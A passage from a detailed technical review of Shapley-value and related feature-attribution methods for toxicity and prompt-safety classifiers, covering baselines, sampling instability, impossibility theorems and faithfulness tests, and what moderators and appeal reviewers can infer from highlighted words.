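Their example is the formula $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ with $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$, so the output is *w*. Setting $x_p$ to 2 or $x_q$ to 3 makes the product zero, so (2, 3) is the natural baseline, and each feature gets half of *w*. With a poor baseline of (1, 1), the output starts at 2*w*. Raising $x_p$ first changes it by −4*w*, and raising $x_p$ second changes it by +2*w*. $x_p$ therefore gets the average, −*w*, and $x_q$ gets zero, even though the two features contribute equally.

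Ren and colleagues' method searches for the baseline that leaves the fewest old and new effects. On two collections of small images, the ratio of these effects was 0.22 and 0.12 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the best of the standard choices. These results are for pixels, and the search takes a lot of computation. For text, a learned baseline could also be a list of numbers that the classifier can process but that matches no word, so nobody could tell the reviewer what "kill" was being compared with.

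### The scale of the score and the size of a player

Log-odds are a common alternative to probabilities. A probability *p* becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 0.5 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Mohammadi uses log-odds because probabilities near 0 and 1 hardly move even when the model's underlying response changes a lot.

For the Python prompt with replacement words, switching from probability to log-odds reverses the sign of the value for "Python", from +0.012 to −0.09. In log-odds, "kill" gets +4.90 and "process" −1.46. The fall from 0.98 to 0.95 when "Python" is added to "kill" is smaller in probability than the rise from 0.55 to 0.60, but more than four times as large in log-odds. In Mohammadi's data, switching from log-odds to probability kept the sign of 695 of the 784 values, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so the scale mattered less than the baseline. He calculated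 both versions from the same model outputs, so sampling noise did not cause the 89 reversals.

Probability seems a better scale than log-odds for most reviewers. In log-odds, a rise from 0.98 to 0.998 is almost three times as large as a rise from 0.40 to 0.60. If the threshold is 0.5, only the second rise changes whether the text is flagged.

Only the units chosen as players can get credit. The classifier reads tokens, but a token can be part of a word, so a highlight may cover half a slur. Whole words are easier to read. Phrases suit expressions whose meaning depends on the combination, like "Python process". With replacement words, that phrase gets −0.19 as a single player, while its two words get a total of −0.177 as separate players. The totals differ because some of the effect arises only when all three words are present, and the phrase gets half of that effect as a single player instead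 of the two thirds its words get separately.

Grouping words into larger units can change the attributions more. In Mohammadi's flight questions, the four price and travel time values received 19 percent of the credit when every word was a player, 41 percent when he grouped the text into ten phrases, and 65 percent when he merged everything except those values into one player. The 41 percent includes credit for the words around each value, such as "costs".

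For long inputs, *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) starts with whole documents as players, then divides only the important documents into sentences and only the important sentences into words. Along with other shortcuts, this cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes in question answering over long documents. A similar search could help a reviewer find the relevant lines in a long flagged conversation. It could also miss some, because a sentence whose words push the score in opposite directions can look unimportant as a whole and never be divided into words.

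### Why highlights change between runs

Every additional player doubles the number of texts to score, so exact values for *n* players need 2ⁿ scores. Mohammadi's 49 pieces would need about 563 trillion scores, which would take almost 18,000 years at a thousand a second. Chen and colleagues describe exact shortcuts for linear models and decision trees, but engineers usually rely on sampling for large neural networks.

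Permutation sampling averages each word's changes in score as for the Python prompt, but over a random sample of the possible orders instead of all of them. Mohammadi used 1,000 orders, which required about 50,000 scores per prompt.

In the table of replacement words, "Python" changes the score by −0.03 in one of the six orders, by +0.05 in two and not at all in three, so a short run of random orders can give it either sign. About 25 random orders are needed to bring the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, down to half of Python's value, and four times as many to halve it again. "Kill" gets at least 0.50 in every order and always ranks first. Sampling is therefore unlikely to hide one dominant word, and most likely to mislead about words with small effects.

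Kernel SHAP samples groups of words instead. It looks for values such that the baseline score plus the values of the words present comes as close as possible to the classifier's score for each group. To arrive at Shapley values, it gives a group *S* the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

which is largest for groups that contain almost none or almost all of the words. Chen and colleagues describe such estimates as random but correct on average. The reviewer, however, sees the result of a single run.

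To measure how much explanations vary between runs, Yang and colleagues explained a BERT model's classification of each of 500 restaurant reviews five times. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws.

| Method | Top 5 tokens shared by two runs | Top 10 tokens shared | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.43 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
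| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 1.09 | 2.47 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 2.45 | 4.38 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 3.73 | 6.93 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 3.41 | 7.02 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a typical number in published work, two runs agreed on about one of the five most important tokens. A moderator shown one run and a colleague shown the other on appeal would see mostly different words. Agreement was somewhat better on a second dataset, of sentence pairs (1.79 of 5 with 200 samples), and in both datasets the results were less stable for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a short phrase can determine the classifier's output, and random samples of a long text seldom contain any particular phrase intact. Neither task was moderation, and a post with one obvious slur would probably give steadier results.

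The highlighted tokens can change between runs even when the numerical error is small. With 25 samples, the mean squared difference between runs on the restaurant reviews rounded to zero, yet the runs shared on average less than one of their top five tokens. When most values are tiny, even small differences between runs can change their order.

More samples help, and so does pairing each sampled group of words with the group of all the other words, which Chen and colleagues recommend as simple and effective. Yang and colleagues instead train a second model, on as few as 5,000 explained texts, to predict the values. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text. It also produces the same values every time, as does Kernel SHAP with a fixed seed. But a highlight that never changes can still be wrong, and the reviewer no longer has variation between runs as a warning.

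### What to record beside a highlight

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline, or presents the result as the one true attribution. Their ten-item checklist for researchers covers the explained output, the features, the baseline, the value function, the sampling and the known weaknesses, among other things. Mohammadi similarly asks for the players, the reference text, the scale and the uncertainty. For the Python prompt, a record along these lines could look like this:

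| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score explained | Probability of a violation, 0.60; threshold 0.50; version of the classifier |
| Players | "kill", "Python", "process"; all other words stayed in place |
| Replacements | "find", "local", "developer"; the text with all three scores 0.05 |
| Calculation | Exact, from eight scores |
| Effect of replacing one word in the full text | "kill" −0.55, "Python" −0.05, "process" +0.35 |
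| Display | Separate colours for words that raised and lowered the score; values below 0.05 unmarked |

If the software had used sampling, the record would also need the number of samples, the random seed and a standard error for each word's attribution, and the display should leave a word unmarked when the sign of its attribution is uncertain.

The row on single replacements follows Mohammadi, who reports both the Shapley value of each piece of a prompt and the effect of removing that piece, because the two can disagree. In one of his flight questions, the price "$350" had a Shapley value of −0.03, with a standard error of 0.02, yet it raised the score of the complete prompt by 1.50. This row is probably the most useful to a reviewer because it describes edits to the text that the user wrote.

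Reviewers with long queues won't read such a table for every flag, so most of it belongs in a log for appeals and audits. The reviewer could see one sentence under the text: "Compared with 'how do I find a local developer', 'kill' raised the score and 'process' lowered it."

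## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

A reviewer who sees only the attributions, with no record of how replacing single words changes the classifier's output, has to guess how an edit would affect the flag. For example, the reviewer might assume that the message would not have been flagged without the word with the highest attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that no rule for making such guesses is reliable for every classifier, even when the attributions are exact.

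### The reviewer's guess as a test

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, with the average output over the baseline as the starting score. Linearity here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

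Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature varies within some range around its present value, and must choose between two answers after seeing only the attributions. A reviewer, for example, might choose between "the flag would stay if this word were different" and "the flag would disappear". Sensitivity is the probability of answering "disappear" when the flag would disappear, and specificity is the probability of answering "stay" when it would stay. Both are worst-case figures, meaning the lowest probability across all possible models.

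Someone who ignores the attributions and always answers "fall" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Someone who flips a coin has 0.5 for each. The theorem states that no way of reading complete and linear attributions can beat this trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

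### Same attribution, different answer

The idea of the proof fits into a small example. Suppose "kill" is the only player in "how do I kill a Python process", its baseline is "find", and the threshold is 0.5. The reviewer wants to know whether "stop" would have cleared the flag. Here are three invented classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with "kill" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
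| Score with "find" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Score with "stop" | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Attribution for "kill" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Would "stop" clear the flag? | yes | no | yes |

A reviewer who sees 0.55 can't tell A from B. If the reviewer answers "yes" to that value with probability *p*, the answer is right for A with probability *p* and for B with probability 1 − *p*. The two probabilities add up to 1, the same total as if the reviewer had flipped a coin. Classifier C shows the opposite failure, since "kill" gets no credit even though replacing it with "stop" would clear the flag.

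Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models always exist under their assumptions. For a model that depends on a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the current output minus the average output over the baseline. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the feature's current value, then change the model's outputs far from that value until the average gives any desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The two models in a pair differ in exactly the respect the user asked about, which is a stronger result than showing that attributions, like any summary, leave something out.

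The formal proof is for continuous inputs, but words are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, though they don't write it out. A position in a text can hold thousands of words, so the theorem should cover the question "would the classifier drop the flag if this word were different?" It should also cover "does the classifier respond to this user's name at all?", as long as the baseline isn't among the alternatives the reviewer has in mind.

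Deletion is an exception when missing words are deleted and the reviewer asks what deletion would do, because the baseline is then the alternative the reviewer is asking about. In that case, the attribution equals the drop in score if there is only one player, but it may not equal it if there are two or more, as in the example of the two classifiers for drug sales.

### Beyond the worst case

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 gives the wrong direction of change for between a quarter and a half of these models.

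They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and compared the real change in output with what the attributions suggested. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and, as a separate task, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, and changes of 1 to 50 percent gave similar results. Simpler methods such as the gradient, the slope of the output at the feature's current value, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

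So the problem isn't limited to models built to cause it. But the image test was harsh, because it tested single pixels while the SHAP software blocked out groups of them. None of the data was text, and a reviewer who asks about a different word has in mind a much larger change than a slightly higher income. The gradient's advantage probably doesn't carry over to text, since nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

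A reviewer may also know things that the theorem leaves out. For example, trained classifiers presumably give similar scores to "stop" and "halt", and knowing this can make a guess better than chance. But the attribution doesn't supply such knowledge, and an operator who relies on it should test it on the classifier in use.

Even careful researchers can read too much into a Shapley value near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took such values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

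### Asking the classifier directly

The proposed remedy is to run the model on the inputs in question. For example, to find out whether changing "kill" to "stop" would clear the flag, the software makes the change and checks the new score.

For numerical features, they calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, the feature varies within a range δ, and only changes in output of at least ε count. Then *n* runs at random points never report an effect that isn't there, and they find a real one with probability of at least

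$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, a range of 5 percent and a minimum effect of 1 percent, five runs detect the effect 92 percent of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90 percent requires about 20,000 runs.

The formula doesn't apply to words, because swapping one word can change a score abruptly. But a reviewer's list of substitutes is finite. Trying 30 alternatives to "kill" takes 30 runs, compared with the roughly 50,000 that Mohammadi used to estimate the Shapley values of one prompt. Trying every combination of 30 alternatives for each of three words takes 27,000 runs. If an alternative clears the flag, the reviewer knows that this edit would have worked, but if none does, an untried word might still have cleared it.

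Attributions can help a reviewer choose which words to try changing. An exact, nonzero value calculated with a fixed baseline also proves that the word changed the score in at least one of the compared texts, because the dummy axiom would otherwise make the value zero. A value of zero doesn't prove that the word had no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. If the classifier adds up separate effects of words, each value is exactly the effect of swapping that word for its baseline. The reviewer can't tell from the values whether the classifier works this way, but running it on a few edited texts would quickly show if it doesn't.

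### Words that could not have mattered

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical standard for which features are relevant to a verdict. A group of features guarantees the verdict if holding them at their present values keeps the verdict the same, whatever values the other features take. The group is minimal if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal group, and irrelevant otherwise.

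Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The case to explain has all four features at 0, so the output is 0. Keeping the last three at 0 guarantees this output, whatever the first one is. No other minimal group of features guarantees it, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value, 0.1719, is the largest of the four in absolute value, while each of the relevant features gets −0.1198.

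The first feature gets credit because the conditional value function averages the output over all inputs that match the known feature values. The average is 3/16 over all 16 possible inputs, but it rises to 3/8 over the eight in which the first feature is 0. The feature is credited with that rise even though it makes no difference once the other three are known.

The positive sign might still reflect how the first feature affects the influence of the others. While it is 0, switching on any one of the others changes the output, but if it were 1, changing them would have no effect. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the explanation by sign, because the first feature neither sets the output to 0 nor can change it. If a highlight is supposed to show a reviewer which words this verdict depended on, the first feature should be unmarked.

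Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are by testing 65,534 classifiers on all 16 inputs. These were all the classifiers with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same output.

| Problem | Classifiers with at least one case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
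| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The comparison ignores signs. The percentages in the middle column, which the paper emphasises, are higher because a classifier is counted if the error occurs on even one of its 16 inputs. Among individual cases, a tenth have a wrong order and about one in 600 have the extreme error of the main example. Neither column estimates the error rate for a safety classifier, because the enumeration gives equal weight to every possible table of outputs, and most of these look nothing like what a classifier would learn from posts.

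Later work by the same group removed some restrictions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, find the same fault in models with continuous outputs, including smooth ones. One of their examples has just two features and adapts easily to a flagged post. The invented classifier below looks only for words A and B, and flags any post that scores above 0.50:

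| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B (the flagged post) | 0.55 |
| A | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 |
| neither | 1.00 |

Deleting A clears the flag, while deleting B changes nothing. If all four combinations of the two words being present or absent are equally likely, the average score is 0.625. It falls to 0.55 when A is present and to 0.475 when B is present. A therefore lowers the score by 0.075 when it is added first and raises it by 0.075 when it is added second, so its average attribution is zero. B's is −0.075. A display that marks only words that raised the score would leave A unmarked, even though deleting it clears the flag. A would still be unmarked if the baseline were the text with both words deleted, because A would then get −0.15 and B −0.30.

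This classifier is odd because it gives its highest score to posts with neither word. The proofs show that Shapley values can't guarantee a correct order of importance. Finding out how often a trained text classifier behaves like this requires measurement.

### A different value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". Two years later, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, put the blame solely on the value function and kept Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with a simpler rule:

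$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the verdict} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from the study of voting power, in which a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva call the results corrected SHAP scores in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). A feature's exact corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the two-word example, A gets 1 and B, which is irrelevant, gets 0.

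The correction can remove information that is useful to reviewers. When words are deleted from the Python prompt, every version that contains "kill" scores above 0.5, so "kill" alone guarantees the flag. Its corrected score is therefore 1, while "Python" and "process" get 0. These scores are logically correct, but they don't show the reviewer that the technical context lowered the classifier's score. Corrected scores also don't distinguish between the two classifiers for drug sales, because "pills" and "discount" get 0.5 each whether the classifier needs one word or both.

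Someone also has to decide which texts count as possible. If other words can fill the gaps, "kill" might no longer guarantee a flag, since "how do I kill time at the airport" could pass. If any string of words is allowed, some strange filling of almost every gap would probably reverse the classifier's decision, and the credit would spread over most of the text.

Checking a guarantee takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, three open positions allow 27 trillion different texts. Logical solvers can avoid trying them all for some kinds of classifier, but Marques-Silva and colleagues consider this approach unlikely to scale to large, complex models, especially because Shapley values require very many such checks. According to Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview, nobody has yet found an efficient exact algorithm for corrected scores.

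Their tool, nuSHAP, therefore checks against a sample of inputs. It counts a group of features as sufficient if no input in the sample has the same values for those features but gets a different verdict. The time for one check is proportional to the number of features times the sample size. In tests, nuSHAP reused the inputs that the SHAP software had drawn and took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per case on tabular data. On images of handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds per case, compared with 281 for SHAP. The tests did not include a text model.

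Checking the rule only on a sample gives a weaker guarantee, because the classifier might break the rule on an input outside the sample. This problem is worse for text. Few posts in a moderation dataset share even five words in the same positions with the flagged post, so five arbitrary words could pass as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample. Sampling altered versions of the flagged post avoids this, but it produces unnatural texts, which are also a problem for ordinary SHAP.

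Létoffé and colleagues also compared each tool's five highest-ranked features, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation between the tools, which fits some datasets better than others. The average overlap was 0.00 on digit images, about 0.4 on Spambase (which describes emails by 57 numbers such as word frequencies), and 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. A low overlap shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking would serve a reviewer better.

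### Rankings that change after retraining

So far the classifier has stayed fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when a developer trains the model again. They consider collinear features, which are correlated and so carry much of the same information, and prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

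- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair, without ties.

"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the attributions, which may misrepresent the classifier. "Complete" here is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau's theorem, which limits what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP has both.

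The proof is short. Suppose "idiot" and "moron" nearly always appear in the same posts. One training run may produce a classifier that relies more on "idiot", and another run one that relies more on "moron". A complete ranking must put one word above the other, say "idiot". If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both classifiers. It then contradicts the attributions of the classifier that relies more on "moron", so it isn't faithful. The only premise is that training can produce both kinds of classifier. Caraker and colleagues show that it can when the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them.

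They also measured how often this happens by training 20 gradient-boosted decision tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 percent of the models. Correlation alone was not enough to make a pair unstable. In a dataset of real loans, three groups of features were correlated but differed clearly in importance, and no pair was unstable.

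A simulation of loan refusals is the closest parallel to individual flags. For 43 percent of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 equivalent models produced the explanation. The main reason switched most often between salary and bonus.

There is less evidence on text. Caraker and colleagues trained a small language model five times to classify sentence sentiment, then compared the importance of neighbouring tokens in ten test sentences. About 15 percent of the pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". They measured importance by the model's attention weights, which aren't Shapley values, and they present the result as suggestive rather than as an extension of the theorem.

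None of this prevents a faithful and complete ranking for a single flag. As Caraker and colleagues point out, a fixed model with a fixed procedure gives a reproducible ranking, and the instability arises when somebody retrains the model or compares it with another. It doesn't affect a moderator who reviews a post with the classifier that flagged it. The theorem matters more on appeal. If the operator has retrained the classifier since the flag, the same post may now have "discount" highlighted instead of "pills", even though the policy hasn't changed, and the user could reasonably take this as a new accusation.

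Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of about 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. In the loan simulation, this gave every applicant a stable main reason. An auditor can sensibly use this method to learn what a training procedure tends to produce. But the average doesn't show what led to a disputed flag, because at least 24 of the 25 models had no part in the decision. The appeals reviewer can find out what the original classifier responded to only if the operator has kept that version.

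## Tests of attributions on toxicity and prompt-safety classifiers

The proofs show what attributions can't guarantee, while tests on trained classifiers can show how often highlights go wrong. Some tests measure faithfulness by changing the highlighted words and recording what happens to the score. Others measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with the ones people would highlight.

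### Removing the marked words

The two usual measures of faithfulness come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Both start from a highlight *R*, a set of words in the text *x*. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

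High comprehensiveness means the classifier needed the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means those words were enough on their own, so a lower value is better, despite the metric's name.

The earlier scores for the Python prompt, with deletion, give these values for a highlight of one word:

| Highlighted word | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with no other player | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
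| kill | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Python | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| process | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

"Kill" does well on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the other two words lowered the score. A word picked at random from the three would average 0.08 on comprehensiveness and 0.27 on sufficiency. A test needs this comparison with a random word because removing any word can change a classifier's score.

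Either measure can mislead on its own. The drug-sales classifier that flags a post for "pills" or "discount" still scores 1 without "pills", so a highlight of "pills" has a comprehensiveness of 0, even though the word is enough for a flag. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is the best result for this classifier. For the classifier that needs both words, the same highlight scores 1 on both measures. Together, the two measures distinguish these classifiers, which Shapley values do not.

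### Scores on hate-speech classifiers

Much of this testing uses HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that supported their choice. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare four attribution methods, and adds about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

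LIME scores many altered copies of a text and fits a weighted sum of the words to the results. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path from a baseline to the text, while Gradient × Input uses only the slope at the text itself. Attention weights show how much weight the model gives each token when it combines them. The researchers removed the words each method ranked highest, either a fixed number or all those above a cutoff. They then measured the fall in the classifier's confidence, which is also called comprehensiveness.

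| Method | English, fixed number | English, cutoff | Hinglish, fixed number | Hinglish, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Integrated Gradients has the largest fall in three of the four columns, but differences in the test setup make the methods hard to compare. When the number of words was fixed, LIME could remove fewer than ten and the other methods up to 25, which alone would make LIME look weaker. On the Hinglish posts, the result for Integrated Gradients doubles when the rule for choosing words changes. Each row also describes a different classifier, because Qureshi and colleagues trained one for each method and penalized it when that method's attributions differed from people's highlights.

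Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tested only attention weights, on ten versions of a HateXplain classifier. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 and sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.29. The two measures had a strong negative correlation, which they call a trade-off. I read it as agreement, because high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so highlights that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other.

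The more serious conflict in their results is that two versions of comprehensiveness rank two classifiers in opposite order. The ordinary version removes a chosen set of words, while the "soft" version disturbs every token in proportion to its weight. On Portuguese comments about politicians, a classifier trained to match its attention to people's highlights scored 0.45 on the ordinary version, and one trained first to predict hidden highlights scored 0.22. On the soft version, the first scored 0.43 and the second 0.61.

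Removing the top-ranked words sometimes barely changes a classifier's confidence. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, trained BERT to detect counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hateful posts. They removed the four highest-ranked tokens one after another, and the median change in confidence was around zero for LIME, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method. LIME did somewhat better than the other two, for which removing a highly ranked token often raised the confidence. Böck and colleagues suggest that the rest of a split word may still carry its meaning, or that a comment with several swearwords hardly changes when it loses one. The second explanation is the "pills" or "discount" problem again, and it would make a faithful highlight score poorly on this test.

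None of these three experiments included SHAP. Böck and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Attanasio and others on misogynous tweets, in which SHAP was more faithful than gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. But the ranking of Integrated Gradients has changed from one experiment to the next, so a ranking on one classifier is weak evidence about the ranking on another.

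### Editing the text instead of masking it

A classifier's score may fall after masking only because the classifier handles unnatural text badly. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) addresses this problem by using a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the marked words so that the text still reads naturally.

They first train the editor to fill gaps in texts so that the result fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

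1. The classifier labels a text, and an attribution method ranks its tokens.
2. The software masks the top 10 percent of the tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the classifier's second-choice label.
4. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the software masks another 10 percent and tries again, up to 50 percent.

A method does well if the editor needs to change few tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested film reviews and news articles with Gemma-2b, a small language model, and counted a text as 50 percent if the label never changed. These are the average percentages with one of their three editors, for a version of the model that they had trained on each task:

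| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random tokens | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Kernel SHAP was no better than choosing tokens at random, and the results were similar with the other two editors. It did a little better on an instruction-tuned version of the model, which had not been trained on the specific task, but it beat random tokens by at most about three points.

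This result counts against using SHAP highlights to find the words that would change a verdict, but it doesn't quite show that exact Shapley values are uninformative. Kernel SHAP works from samples, so its top tokens can change from one run to the next, and a noisy estimate would do badly in this test even if the exact values did well. Integrated Gradients was at a similar disadvantage because the experiment calculated it in only five steps. The simplest methods did best, perhaps because removing one token from the full text is close to what the test measures.

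The experiment also shows when masking is a problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called an altered text unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original texts. When Kernel SHAP chose which tokens to alter in short film reviews, 98.5 percent of the masked texts were unnatural for the instruction-tuned model, compared with 81 percent of those with deletions and 2 to 6 percent of the edited ones. For the model trained on the task, hardly any altered text was unnatural, whatever replaced the tokens, possibly because such training makes a model less sensitive to odd language. The measure could therefore be missing the problem. But the attribution methods also ranked similarly under all the replacement methods for this model, which was not true for the instruction-tuned one.

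Masking is therefore probably good enough for comparing methods on a classifier trained for one policy. An operator who asks a general-purpose model whether a text breaks the rules has more reason to use edits instead. Another solution is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns from masked text throughout its training, so that a missing word is a normal input.

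The editor adds uncertainty because it may change a label by exploiting a quirk of the classifier. Editing a long text also takes a lot of computation. This study did not test toxicity. In content moderation, the editor would also have to write convincing abuse whenever the test starts from a harmless post.

### Single trigger words on false positives

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined which words SHAP highlights when a toxicity classifier is wrong. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and tested it on 4,000 more. On some false positives, SHAP assigned most of the attribution to a single swearword or political term. One example is a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients usually spread the attribution over more words.

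Dhara and Sheth call this a serious weakness of SHAP. But if the classifier flagged the comment because of one word, a faithful attribution should mark that word, and the fault would be in the classifier.

The classifier's results make this quite likely. It flagged 314 test comments, of which 118 were not toxic according to the dataset. Its accuracy was 94 percent, but so few comments are toxic that a program that never flagged anything would have reached 92 percent. Some of the 118 may be borderline cases, since the dataset gives each comment a toxicity score and the researchers counted everything below 0.5 as not toxic.

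Tests on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with dangerous-looking words, also suggest that the fault is in the classifier. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same model architecture on different collections of prompts. The model wrongly flagged 34 percent of the safe XSTest prompts after training on AEGIS2.0, but only 6 percent after training on WildGuardMix, so the difference must come from what it learned. An attribution that marked "kill" as the reason for one of the AEGIS2.0 model's wrong flags could well be accurate.

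Dhara and Sheth can't tell whether SHAP marked the right words in their own examples, because they chose to study individual cases instead of running a faithfulness test. A simple test would be to delete the trigger word and check whether the flag disappears, then put the word into a few harmless sentences and check whether the classifier flags those too. If both happen, SHAP has correctly shown that the classifier follows a crude rule. If the flag remains after the deletion, either SHAP marked the wrong word or another word in the comment was also enough for a flag, and the tester would have to delete more words to find out which.

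The disagreement with Integrated Gradients doesn't show which method is right, and agreement wouldn't have either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found that SHAP and gradient methods agreed well with each other about features inside a small language model, but poorly with the effects of changing those features.

A highlight on one word is not enough for reviewers to conclude that a flag is a false positive. Dhara and Sheth found that SHAP also concentrated on a few explicit insults, such as "moron", in comments that the classifier flagged correctly.

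### Finding bias against groups

A reviewer or auditor may want to know whether a flag depended on a word like "Muslim" or "black". Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions reveal this. They applied 16 variants of attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP, to comments that mention race, gender or religion, excluding those that refer to a group by a slur.

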